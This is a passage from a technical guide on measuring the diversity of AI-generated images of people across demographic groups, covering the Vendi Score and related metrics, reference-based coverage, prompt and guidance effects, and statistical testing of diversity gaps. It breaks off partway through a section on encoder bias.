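Step 3 is the unfamiliar one. Picture each embedding as an arrow of length 1, and choose perpendicular directions that line up with the arrows as well as possible. Each eigenvalue is the share of the arrows' total squared length that lies along one of those directions. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the entropy formula can treat them like the shares of species in a wood. (This works for any similarity function that is "positive semidefinite", which means that it never produces a negative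 eigenvalue. Cosine similarity qualifies, but a table of human similarity ratings may not.)

Take four images that all share similarity 0.6:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6&0.6&0.6\\0.6&1&0.6&0.6\\0.6&0.6&1&0.6\\0.6&0.6&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

After division by 4, the eigenvalues are (1 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.7 and three equal values of (1 − 0.6)/4 = 0.1. The largest reflects what the four images have in common, and the other three reflect their differences. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.940, and its exponential, the diversity score, is 2.56. If each pair of images has a similarity of 0.2 instead, the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the score is 3.79.

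The Vendi Score is an effective number, so a set that scores 2.56 is as diverse as 2.56 images with nothing in common. A set of identical images scores 1, and a set of $n$ completely dissimilar images scores $n$. Friedman and Dieng point out that effective numbers allow comparison by ratio, so an auditor can say that one group's images are twice as varied as another's. That comparison is always relative to the similarity function, and a different encoder would give different scores. The score is also not a count of the kinds of face in a set. Scores also depend on the number of images, which is why *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generators that lose variety during training, compares only sets of equal size.

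### What the average hides

In the toy example of bearded and robed men, any two men in group A had a similarity of 1/3. If group A instead had two identical men with beards, glasses and suits, and two identical men in robes with no beards or glasses, two of the six pairs would match completely and the other four would share nothing. The mean pairwise similarity would be 2/6, which is still 1/3.

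Most people would call the original group A more varied, and the Vendi Score agrees. Group A has eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 and scores 3.46. The two pairs have eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0 and score 2.00. (Group B, in which three of the four men were identical, scores 1.44.)

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a starker example, using 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance between points is 0.71 when they are spread evenly, but rises to 0.91, the highest possible, when four points sit at each corner. A developer who tuned a model to maximise average distance could therefore end up with a few extreme types, each repeated many times.

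### Giving more or less weight to rare images

The Vendi Score belongs to a family. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, replaced the Shannon entropy with a more general one due to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, which has an adjustable order $q$:

$$VS_q=\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary Vendi Score. Orders below 1 give more weight to rare kinds of image, and orders above 1 give more weight to common kinds. At order 0, the score is the number of positive eigenvalues, and at infinite order it is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. For any set of images, the score never increases as $q$ rises.

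Order 2 is the easiest to compute, because it doesn't require eigenvalues:

$$VS_2=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}^2}$$

The order-2 score is 1 divided by the average squared similarity, counting each image's similarity with itself. Some papers report its logarithm, called Rényi kernel entropy, so readers should check which one a paper uses. Squaring the similarities gives very similar pairs more weight than a plain average would, so a few of them can count for more than many mildly similar ones.

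| Four images | Mean pairwise similarity | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All share 0.2 | 0.20 | 3.79 | 3.57 | 2.50 |
| All share 1/3 | 0.33 | 3.46 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| All share 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 1.43 |

The ranking of the last two rows depends on the order. At order 1, four images with a pairwise similarity of 0.6 score as more diverse than two identical pairs, but at order 2 they score as slightly less diverse. An auditor who chose the order after seeing the results could therefore choose which set ranks higher.

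Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because order 1 can overlook rare kinds of item, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. Their advice on measuring diversity does not transfer well to this kind of audit. Suppose a model returns the same man in 97 of 100 images and three other men once each, and the four men are completely dissimilar. Order 0.1 gives a score of 3.25, order 1 gives 1.18 and order 2 gives 1.06. The score at order 0.1 is high because the model can draw four men, but a user will usually get the same one, which the higher orders reflect better. Low orders also give more weight to occasional malformed faces. Order 1 is a reasonable main score, with order 2 as a check.

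### Why each group needs its own score

It might seem simpler to score all the images together. The partitioning property of the Vendi Score shows what goes wrong. If several groups are completely dissimilar from one another, and group $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the images, the pooled score is

$$VS_{\text{pooled}}=e^{H(p)}\prod_i VS_i^{\,p_i}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the shares. For two groups of equal size, $e^{H(p)}$ is 2, and the rest is the square root of the product of their scores. If one group scores 2 and the other 8, the pooled score is 2 × √16 = 8. If both groups score 4, the pooled score is also 8. The pooled number is the same whether the model treats the groups alike or makes one four times as varied as the other.

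Ecologists call the variety within sites alpha diversity, the difference between sites beta diversity, and the total gamma diversity. A diversity audit compares the alpha diversities of different groups, and a pooled score is a gamma diversity. Real groups of faces are never completely dissimilar, so the formula won't hold exactly, but pooling still mixes variety within groups with differences between them. At order 2 the pooled scores would differ (6.4 and 8), but an auditor couldn't tell from the 6.4 which group was the uniform one.

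Pooling images from different prompts causes a similar problem. Images from "a Korean nurse" and "a Korean farmer" differ partly because the prompts do, so a group with more varied prompts can score higher even if the model adds no more variety for that group. *Scendi Score* (Ospanov and Jalali, 2024) introduces a measure that separates the variety a model adds from the variety already in the prompts. If the prompts differ between groups only in the group's name, an auditor can instead score each prompt separately and average the results.

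### What a perfect score would do

Mironov and Prokhorenkova ask what any diversity score should do when the number of items stays fixed, and propose three axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if some items move further apart and none move closer together, the score rises.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing a distinct item with a copy of another item lowers the score.
- **Continuity:** the score changes smoothly as the distances change.

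None of the 14 existing scores examined satisfies all three properties. Mean pairwise distance fails uniqueness, as the points piled in the corners show. The order-2 score fails it too. The ordinary Vendi Score fails both monotonicity and uniqueness. In one example, three points lie on a circle, and moving one further from the other two lowers the Vendi Score from 1.941 to 1.916.

That example involves a negative cosine, which may be uncommon among portraits, but positive similarities can cause the same problem. Suppose images 1 and 2 have similarity 0, and each has similarity 0.7 with image 3. Image 3 is then almost a blend of the other two and adds little. If the similarity of images 1 and 2 rises to 0.1, the score rises from 1.93 to 2.01, because image 3 is no longer so close to a blend. The effect is small, but it is a reason not to base a finding on a difference in the second decimal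 place.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two scores that satisfy all three axioms, but computing either is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast enough for large sets. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found a practical alternative for embeddings compared by ordinary straight-line distance. They place a mound of volume 1 over each embedding and measure the total volume that the mounds cover, counting overlaps once. A duplicate adds nothing, and a distant image adds nearly 1. Two images at distance $r$ score

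$$1+\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+4\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the mounds. The exact score satisfies the axioms, and a randomised method approximates it in a time that grows only in proportion to the number of images. The user has to choose $\sigma$, however, and that choice decides how far apart two faces must be to count as different.

Using the axioms for audits has a deeper problem. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that a score satisfying both uniqueness and continuity does not depend on which items a set repeats. They consider this correct because they use "diversity" to mean how much of the space of possible outputs a set covers. By that standard, 97 copies of one man and one each of three others are as diverse as 25 copies of each man. Someone who asks the model for a single picture would notice a large difference. A score that satisfies the axioms can therefore be used to test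 whether a model can produce variety, but not whether it usually does.

### Variety, balance and disparity

A framework that Stirling published in 2007 helps to sort this out. Drawing on ecology, economics and studies of science and technology, Stirling divided diversity into three components. Variety is the number of categories present, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. (Variety has a narrower meaning here than in "within-group variety", which covers all three.)

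The Vendi Score responds to all three components of diversity (variety, balance and disparity). For variety, a set of images showing four completely dissimilar men in equal numbers scores 4, while a set showing two scores 2. For balance, the score for the four men falls to 1.18 if they appear in the proportions 97, 1, 1 and 1. For disparity, four men in equal numbers score 3.79 if each pair has a similarity of 0.2, but 2.56 if each pair has a similarity of 0.6. A low score could therefore mean that a model draws few types of person, that it favours one type, or that its types are much alike, and an auditor can only tell which by looking at the images.

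Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, used Stirling's components to test 21 embedding-based scores. They built series of five datasets, of 10,000 items each, in which one component increased while the other two stayed fixed. For variety, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50. For balance, the datasets ranged from one category holding half the items to all categories holding equal shares. For disparity, the number of broader families that the 50 categories belonged to rose from 10 to 50. A good score should put the five datasets in the right order, and Su and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation (1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse).

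Su and colleagues ran the test on simulated points and on sentences from English Wikipedia, with topics as the categories. Six scores came close to perfect on all three components on the simulated points. No score did so on the sentences, where mean pairwise distance did about half as well as in the simulation. The Vendi Score, Rényi kernel entropy and a score called Graph Entropy beat mean pairwise distance on every component in both settings. Su and colleagues therefore advise against using it. If no single component matters most, they recommend Graph Entropy, followed by the order-1 Vendi Score.

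Their first choice, Graph Entropy, has a serious flaw for diversity audits. To compute it, one divides an item's distances to all the others by their sum, finds the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up the results for all items. Because of the division, shrinking every distance by the same factor does not change the score. Four images that all share similarity 0.6 and four that all share 0.2 both score 4 × ln 3, or 4.39. A model could draw one group as near copies of a single face and still get the maximum score, provided the copies were all equally close. The benchmark would not reveal this flaw, because it varied how the items were grouped and never shrank all the distances in a dataset together. The Vendi Score is the better of the two for auditing homogenization.

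The benchmark has other limits for image audits. It tested text, not images. The ranking of scores depended partly on the encoder, and with one other encoder, mean pairwise distance did reasonably well on variety and balance. Su and colleagues checked only whether a score ordered the datasets correctly, so an auditor can't tell from their results whether a diversity gap of 20% is twice as bad as one of 10%.

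### Tests on images, and scores for one attribute

The closest test on images comes from Google DeepMind's *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025). Raters saw two sets of eight generated images and chose the set that was more diverse in a named attribute, such as the colour of apples. The study collected 24,591 judgements of five image generators. Raters chose the set with the higher Vendi Score about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 80% for pairs of sets in which the raters had counted clearly different numbers of variants of the attribute, such as colours or materials.

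So the score detects large differences better than subtle ones, at least for apples and chairs. The prompts did not cover people, and human raters may be more sensitive to faces.

The same study found that people need to know which attribute to judge. In a pilot with known answers, raters comparing sets of eight images were right 26.7% of the time when the question didn't name the attribute and 53.3% when it did. Accuracy rose to 77.9% when they also had to count the different versions of the attribute before answering. Asking raters how many different hairstyles they see is therefore a better check on a computed score than asking whether "the women look diverse."

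Some newer scores measure diversity in a single attribute. *T-DIG* (2026) computes the Vendi Score from a similarity function that takes a written description of one visual aspect, such as pose or lighting. *Composing People Together* (2026) evaluates scenes with several people using GRADE, a method that doesn't use embeddings. In GRADE, a language model writes questions about the subject of the prompt, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and a second model answers them for each image. The score is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

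For the toy men, the results would look like this:

| Attribute | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Beard or none | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Glasses or none | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Suit or robe | 1.00 | 0.00 |

These scores show that group B is uniform in beards and clothing but not in glasses, which a single Vendi Score of 1.44 could not show. However, someone has to think of the attributes to measure. If every woman in a set has the same jawline and no question covers jaws, the scores will not reflect it. The model that answers the questions may also be less accurate for some groups than for others.

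### Scores that need real photographs

The scores so far use only the generated images. Others compare those images with a reference set of real photographs and measure how much of the real variety the model reproduces. These scores are useful when groups differ in breadth, as "Korean" and "White" do, because they compare each group with its own reference set.

The two best-known scores of this kind are recall and coverage, and both are computed from balls in the embedding space. For recall, each ball is centred on a generated image and reaches to its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real photographs that fall inside at least one ball. A single bizarre generated image can inflate recall, because it has no close neighbours and its huge ball may contain many photographs that the model could never have produced. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative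 Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced coverage partly for this reason. For coverage, the balls are centred on the real photographs instead, and the score is the share of balls that contain at least one generated image. If 40 of 100 photographs have a generated image within their ball, coverage is 0.40.

*DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of world regions, tested five image generators on everyday objects, with prompts such as "car", "car in Africa" and "car in" a particular country. Its main reference set held photographs taken by residents of six regions, with 180 for each of 27 kinds of object in each region. When the prompt named a region, coverage tended to be lower for Africa, East Asia and West Asia than for Europe and the Americas. Consistent with Africa's lower coverage, generated images of cars in Africa nearly always showed boxy SUVs in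 rural or desert settings, which were rare in the photographs. Naming a country instead of a region raised coverage for most regions and for every model but one.

The result for Africa also depended on the reference photographs. Adding the region to the prompt generally lowered scores against the main reference set, but it raised Africa's scores against a second set, Dollar Street, whose photographers had sought out poor and remote places. Hall and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped images resembled Dollar Street's photographs more closely. A model can therefore score high on coverage by matching a narrow reference set. An auditor who uses coverage needs equal numbers of photographs of each group, from comparable sources, and should repeat the comparison with a second set if one exists.

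These scores have faults even when the photographs are good. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six reference-based diversity scores on simple artificial cases, and every score failed many of the tests. Coverage passed both tests in which a generator stops producing some of the real types. Recall passed when the types disappeared one at a time but not when they all faded together. No score reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, which is roughly the case for a group whose members differ in every way except that they all wear robes. The paper concludes that none of these scores can establish that a model is good in absolute terms. An auditor can still use them to compare groups, but not to conclude that a score of 0.40 is enough.

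### Choosing a score

The choice depends mainly on what the auditor wants to find out:

| Aim | Score | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Compare overall variety between groups | Vendi Score, order 1 | Doesn't show what the images have in common |
| Detect one dominant type | Vendi Score, order 2 or infinite | Gives little weight to rare types |
| Find out whether rare types appear at all | Vendi Score, order 0.1 to 0.5 | Malformed images can raise it |
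| Find which trait is uniform | Entropy of one named attribute | Misses traits that nobody listed |
| Measure how much real variety is missing | Coverage | Depends on the reference photographs |
| Compare with older audits | Mean pairwise similarity | Can hide clusters of near copies |

For most audits of generated people, it is sensible to choose the order-1 Vendi Score as the main measure before generating any images, compute it separately for each group, and report the diversity gap as a ratio. The order-2 score and mean pairwise similarity take little extra computation. If the measures rank the groups differently, the auditor should report the disagreement and look for clusters of near copies, which are a likely cause.

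An auditor with reference photographs can also compute the Vendi Score of an equal number of photographs from each group. Suppose group A scores 6 for its generated images and 12 for its photographs, while group B scores 4 and 5. Group A's generated images are more varied than group B's, but they have only half the variety of group A's photographs, compared with 80% for group B. The audit should include both comparisons to show how varied the images users see are and how much variety the model has left out.

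## Generating the images and testing the difference

Two groups can get different diversity scores because the model generates more varied images of one of them. The difference can also come from inconsistent prompt wording, unequal numbers of scored images, or an unlucky batch of seeds. An auditor can rule out most of these other explanations by planning the sample before generating any images.

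### Matched prompts, and several of them

Auditors usually write templates with a slot for the group, such as "a photo of a [group] woman waiting for a bus", so that the prompts for different groups differ in only one word. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) filled one template with 14 ethnic or national terms, two sexes and eight occupations, and ran the resulting 224 prompts on 27 image generators, with five images per prompt. This design suited their study of how attractive the faces are, because each face gets its own score. A diversity audit compares images in pairs, and five images make only ten pairs, so it needs fewer prompts and many more images per prompt.

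One template is still too few. Balestri found that GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99.2% of its images of "a human being" but in only 27.5% of its images of "someone". An auditor who used only one of these prompts would have badly misjudged the model's default gender. That result concerns representation, but there is no reason to expect variety within a group to depend less on wording. The templates should cover different activities and settings, and the auditor should fix the list before seeing any scores.

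### Guidance strength

Settings have to be the same for every group, and the one that matters most for variety is usually guidance. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\hat\epsilon=(1+\beta)\,\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\beta\,\epsilon_{\text{no prompt}}$$

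A larger $\beta$ makes images match the prompt more closely but suppresses the less common ones. Guidance roughly raises each image's fit to the prompt to a power. Suppose two looks are equally common in the training images, but one fits the words "Nigerian woman" twice as well. Without guidance, it appears twice as often. Raising the fit to the third power makes it appear 8 times as often, and raising it to the seventh makes it 128 times.

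Experiments support this. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance weight of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered both recall and the Vendi Score. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows that stronger guidance can change the whole composition of an image and push different samples towards similar patterns. The timing of guidance also matters. In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance late in the process reduced variety in the details, making the flying cars in a futuristic city nearly identical.

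None of these experiments compared demographic groups, but the arithmetic suggests that guidance may reduce variety more for some groups than for others. If one look fits a group's name twice as well as another, the seventh power makes it 128 times as common, but if it fits only 1.1 times as well, it becomes only about twice as common. Groups with a strong visual stereotype could therefore lose the most variety. It makes sense to run the main audit at the default guidance setting, which is what most users get, and to repeat part of it at a lower and a higher one. If the gap between groups appears only under strong guidance, the developer may be able to shrink it by lowering the setting.

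### Prompts that the service rewrites

Many commercial services change the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, a chat model that calls the image tool automatically revises the prompt and returns the new wording in a field called `revised_prompt`. Google's Imagen 3 and 4 had a rewriter that added detail to prompts and was on by default, though users could switch it off. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the service returned the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. With a longer prompt, an auditor who left the rewriter on couldn't see what the image model had received.

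Automatic prompt rewriting can increase or reduce the variety of the images. They will differ more if the rewriter invents new details each time, because the prompts will differ, and less if it adds the same headscarf every time. It might increase variety for White women and reduce it for Middle Eastern women. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.62 between how rich and unrepetitive users' prompts were and the Vendi Score of the resulting images. That study did not test automatic rewriting, so it only makes an effect plausible.

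The auditor should save every revised prompt. Where the service allows it, the auditor should run the audit both with rewriting, to see what users get, and without it, to see what the image model does by itself. OpenAI also lets developers send prompts to an image model without going through a chat model. Where neither option exists, the audit measures the whole service, and the auditor should say so in the write-up.

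The record should also include the exact model name, the date and all the settings. It is safest to keep the images too, because it may be impossible to generate them again. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* lists DALL-E 3 as retired from its Azure service since 4 March 2026, so nobody can repeat an audit of it there. Even when a model is still available, saving the seeds may not be enough. On Imagen, a seed gave repeatable output only with the watermark switched off, according to Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images*.

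### Errors that count as variety

Some requests will fail. The service may refuse, or return two people, a distorted face or the wrong format. In one experiment in *DebiasPI* (2025), 93 of 200 DALL-E 3 images had two panels, one showing a person before career success and the other after it, and the panels sometimes showed people of different races or genders. A score based on whole images would count a mixture of one-panel and two-panel images as variety.

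The clearest example is *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method called SODA and used it to audit 8,000 images of objects from five models. Each prompt asked for one of eight everyday objects, either with no group named or for one of nine demographic groups, as in "car for women, one product only, no people". Each model generated 20 images per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled attributes such as colour and body type. The concentration score is 1 minus the ratio of the labels' entropy to its maximum, averaged over the attributes, so a score of 1 means that all 20 images have the same label for every attribute.

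In 852 cases, or 26.6% of those checked, all 20 images shared the same value of an attribute. For example, every laptop that Flux.2 Pro drew for women was rose gold. Stable Diffusion XL and Imagen 4 looked more diverse than the other three models, with average concentrations of 0.40 and 0.34, compared with 0.51 to 0.63. But Stable Diffusion XL broke the prompt in 56.4% of its images, and Imagen 4 in 22.2%, by adding people, drawing several products or laying the picture out like a magazine page. The other models rarely did so.

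Choi and colleagues conclude that these two models appear diverse because they follow prompts poorly. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Imagen made fewer prompt errors than Stable Diffusion XL and still scored as more diverse. An auditor can find out how much the errors contribute by separately scoring the images that follow the prompt.

Choi and colleagues also show how much the wording of a template matters. Changing "for women" to "targeted at women", and likewise for other groups, raised concentration by 6.6% on average. Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" made the objects for different groups 30.9% more alike, but its effect on variety within each group depended on the model. Concentration fell by 5.5% in Flux.2 Pro and rose by 9.9% in GPT Image-1 and 19.3% in Qwen-Image. GPT Image-1 had replaced separate stereotypes for men's and women's cars with a single default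 car. (The changes in concentration were not statistically significant overall.)

Before generating any images, an auditor should write down the rules for which ones will count. These rules can reasonably differ between audits. Alvero and colleagues kept cartoon-like images because that was how the models had responded to the prompt, while an auditor interested in photographs of faces might drop them. Whatever the rules, the auditor should report the scores with and without the rejected images, and how many attempts each group needed. If the auditor keeps retrying until every group has 100 good images and reports only those, readers won't see that the service refused, say, a third of the prompts about one group.

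### Weighting by quality

Instead of removing bad images, an auditor can give them less weight. Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Aesthetics*, did this in CUBE, an early benchmark of how well image models handle different cultures. They multiplied the average quality of a set by its Vendi Score and divided by the number of images:

$$qVS=\bar q\times\frac{VS}{n}$$

The quality scores came from HPS-v2, a model trained on 790,000 human preferences between images. Kannen and colleagues generated eight images at a time from prompts such as "Image of tourist landmarks", identified the landmark in each, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. When only pictures of the same landmark counted as similar, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.84 for diversity and Imagen 2 scored 0.73 before weighting by quality. Stable Diffusion XL's images had lower average quality (0.22 against 0.25),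 and after weighting both models scored 0.18.

Weighting is risky when the sets show different groups of people. If two groups are equally varied but the quality model gives one an average of 0.30 and the other 0.24, the first group's weighted score will be 25% higher. The generator may have drawn the second group less well, or the quality model may rate the first group's faces higher for reasons unrelated to how well they are drawn. Alvero and colleagues cite an audit which found that aesthetic scoring models rate images of some demographic groups above others. A quality threshold could also skew the comparison by removing more images of one group. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality. Reporting the two numbers separately lets readers see whether a gap comes from the diversity scores or the quality scores.

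### Why the groups need equal numbers of images

The Vendi Score tends to rise as a set grows, even when the images stay just as similar to one another:

| Images in the set | Every pair has similarity 0.2 | Every pair has similarity 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.79 | 2.56 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 7.19 | 3.78 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 63.5 | 12.1 | 5.3 |

An auditor who scored four images of a varied group and eight of a uniform one would get 3.79 and 3.78, and would miss a large difference. Dividing by the number of images, as Kannen and colleagues did to make sets of different sizes comparable, does not solve this. At similarity 0.6, four images would score 2.56/4, or 0.64, and eight would score 3.78/8, or 0.47. (It did no harm in CUBE, where every set had eight images.)

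To correct for this, the auditor scores the same number of images from each group. If 200 images of one group and 170 of another are usable, the auditor draws 170 at random from the 200, scores them, repeats this many times and averages the scores. Mean pairwise similarity doesn't need this correction because its expected value is the same for any number of images, though a small set gives a noisier estimate.

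Even with equal numbers of images in each group, the ratio between the groups' scores depends on how many images the auditor uses, as the last column of the table shows. Real images do not keep the same similarity as in the table, so their scores eventually level off. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) examined when this happens. With cosine similarity and embeddings of 768 numbers, the score for a varied collection of photographs had nearly settled by 5,000 images. The score must level off in this case because 768 numbers allow at most 768 perpendicular directions, and therefore at most 768 positive eigenvalues. A Gaussian similarity function has no such limit, and the score computed with one was still climbing at 20,000 images.

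Ospanov and Farnia also prove that the order-2 score converges for every similarity function that gives each image a similarity of 1 with itself. But the guarantee is too loose to use as an error bar. For a score of 4 from 1,000 images, it places the true value between about 1.4 and 41, with 95% confidence.

Few audits have 5,000 images of each group, so their scores will usually be lower than they would be with unlimited images. An auditor should therefore publish the number of images next to every ratio. The auditor can also plot the scores for 50, 100 and 200 images to see whether the gap is still growing.

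### Variety from the prompts and variety from the model

The Scendi Score separates the variety that a model adds from the variety already in the prompts. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to do this. It multiplies, entry by entry, a matrix of similarities between the images and a matrix of similarities between their prompts. The Conditional Vendi Score is the Vendi Score of this product divided by the Vendi Score of the prompts. Dividing the ordinary Vendi Score of the images by the conditional score gives the part that comes from the prompts.

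Suppose an auditor has two images of a nurse and two of a farmer, and treats the two prompts as completely dissimilar. Images from the same prompt have a similarity of 0.6, and images from different prompts have a similarity of 0.2. The four images together score 3.22. The prompts score 2 and the product matrix scores 3.30, so the conditional score is 3.30/2 = 1.65. The remaining factor, 3.22/1.65 = 1.95, comes from the prompts, so most of the apparent variety exists because the auditor asked for two different jobs.

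Jalali and colleagues tested the conditional score on Stable Diffusion XL images of up to ten kinds of animal. The ordinary Vendi Score rose with the number of kinds, whether or not the prompts named them. The conditional score rose clearly when the prompt asked only for "an animal", but only slightly when the prompts named the kind, such as a camel or a fox, because the choice of animal then came from the prompt.

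For a small audit, scoring each prompt separately and averaging the scores is still simpler. Two images with similarity 0.6 score 1.65, the same as the conditional score in the example. The two methods always agree when the prompts are completely dissimilar and have equal numbers of images and equal scores. The conditional score also needs a lot of data. Its full version had not settled at 25,000 images, though an approximation and the order-2 version settled by about 15,000. The conditional score is more useful when every image has its own prompt, as in a log of real users' requests or when a service rewrites the prompt each time.

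### Testing the gap

The ratio between two groups' scores would change with a new batch of seeds or a new set of templates. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the images, with replacement, and rescoring it, thousands of times. This works badly for the Vendi Score because drawing with replacement produces duplicates, and Friedman and Dieng show that a duplicate only adds weight to an image already in the set. A hundred completely dissimilar images score 100, but a typical resample contains only about 63 of them, some several times, and scores about 57. A set of identical images scores 1 either way. The bootstrap therefore lowers the more varied group's score more than the other's, which makes the gap look smaller. Drawing random halves of each set without replacement avoids the duplicates.

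Resampling images captures only the variation due to the seeds. To account for the choice of templates, the auditor can compute the ratio for each template and then resample the templates. Drawing a template more than once does no harm, because it repeats a computed ratio and doesn't add duplicate images to a set. The auditor can also redraw half the images within each chosen template. Using too few resamples makes the intervals less robust. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own intervals, which used only ten resamples because some of its scores were slow to compute. With fewer than about ten templates, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, and an ordinary t interval on the logarithms of the ratios is safer.

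A permutation test estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear if the group labels made no difference. Choi and colleagues used one to check whether naming a group changed the objects. They shuffled the labels 10,000 times for each of 360 combinations of model, object and group. At the 1% level, 269 of the combinations were significant, compared with about four expected by chance.

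An auditor can test a diversity gap better by swapping the two groups' scores within a template than by shuffling individual images. A shuffled set would mix Korean and Norwegian faces, for example, and could be more varied than either real set. If the group made no difference to variety, swapping the scores would not matter, so the auditor can compare the real average gap with the averages from every possible combination of swaps. Eight templates give 256 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. Five templates give only 32, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.06, however large the gap.

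Testing many pairs of groups produces false alarms. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and about two will differ at the 5% level even if the model treats all ten alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method applies that strict threshold only to the smallest p-value, then a slightly looser one to each larger p-value in turn. Alvero and colleagues ran 54 comparisons between White and Black faces on their two main measures of attractiveness. Fifty had p-values below 0.001, and 46 remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. Choosing a few comparisons in advance loses less statistical power than testing every pair and correcting for all the tests.

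With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so the auditor should also decide in advance how small a gap is worth reporting. Splitting one group's images at random and comparing the halves shows what ratios arise by chance. Establishing which differences viewers would notice is harder. Albuquerque and colleagues compared the Vendi Score with human judgements but left out pairs of sets that raters found equally diverse, so their agreement rates do not show how small a difference people can see. An auditor could show raters pairs of sets with known ratios and find the smallest ratio at which most of them choose the more varied set.

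### An invented audit

All the figures in this example are invented. An auditor compares images of women from group A with images of women from groups B, C and D, using one model at its default settings. The auditor makes 60 attempts per group with each of eight templates, and decides beforehand that a ratio below 1.10 is too small to matter. Refusals and failed images remove 12 of the 480 attempts for group A and 41 for group B. The smallest set for any template and group has 50 usable images, so every score is an average over random draws of 50.

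| Template | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 9.0 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| At work | 12.0 | 10.0 | 1.20 |
| Cooking | 10.4 | 8.0 | 1.30 |
| Walking down a street | 14.0 | 10.0 | 1.40 |
| Reading | 9.9 | 9.0 | 1.10 |
| At a party | 12.6 | 14.0 | 0.90 |
| Exercising | 12.5 | 10.0 | 1.25 |
| Waiting for a bus | 11.5 | 10.0 | 1.15 |

Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives a diversity gap of 1.21, with a 95% t interval from 1.06 to 1.38. Of the 256 combinations of swaps, 6 give an average at least as far from equality, so the p-value is 6/256, or 0.023. The p-values for the comparisons with groups C and D are 0.008 and 0.31. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value, 0.008, with 0.05/3, or 0.017, and the next, 0.023, with 0.05/2, or 0.025, so the gaps with B and C are both significant. The gap with B would not be significant under the Bonferroni correction,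 which applies the 0.017 threshold to every test.

The auditor can report that the model drew group B with less variety than group A, and that the best estimate of the gap is 21%. But the interval extends below 1.10, so the gap may be too small to matter by the auditor's own standard. The party template shows the opposite difference, and the auditor should look at those images before trusting the average. Group B also lost more than three times as many images as group A, so the auditor should rescore the sets with the failed images included. If random halves show that the seeds change each ratio by only a few per cent, generating more images of the same eight scenes would barely narrow the interval, and the money would be better spent on new templates.

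## Checking whether the encoder treats groups alike

The main threat to the validity of a diversity audit is an encoder that rates the faces of one group as more similar to each other than those of another. The resulting diversity gap will appear with every template and every seed, and a larger sample will only make it look more certain. A statistical test can show that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether the encoder caused it, because every image goes through the same encoder.

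### How an encoder can create a gap

Suppose an encoder learned mostly from photographs of White Europeans. Their hair and eye colours vary widely, so an encoder that represents those colours will do well in training. Koreans differ less in hair and eye colour and more in other features, which the encoder may represent poorly. It would then give similar embeddings to a varied set of Korean faces, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the generator produces nearly identical Korean faces.

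An encoder can also add something that all members of a group share. Treat each embedding as an arrow of length 1 with two perpendicular parts, one common to the group ($g$) and one particular to the image ($e_i$):

$$u_i=\sqrt{a}\,g+\sqrt{1-a}\,e_i$$

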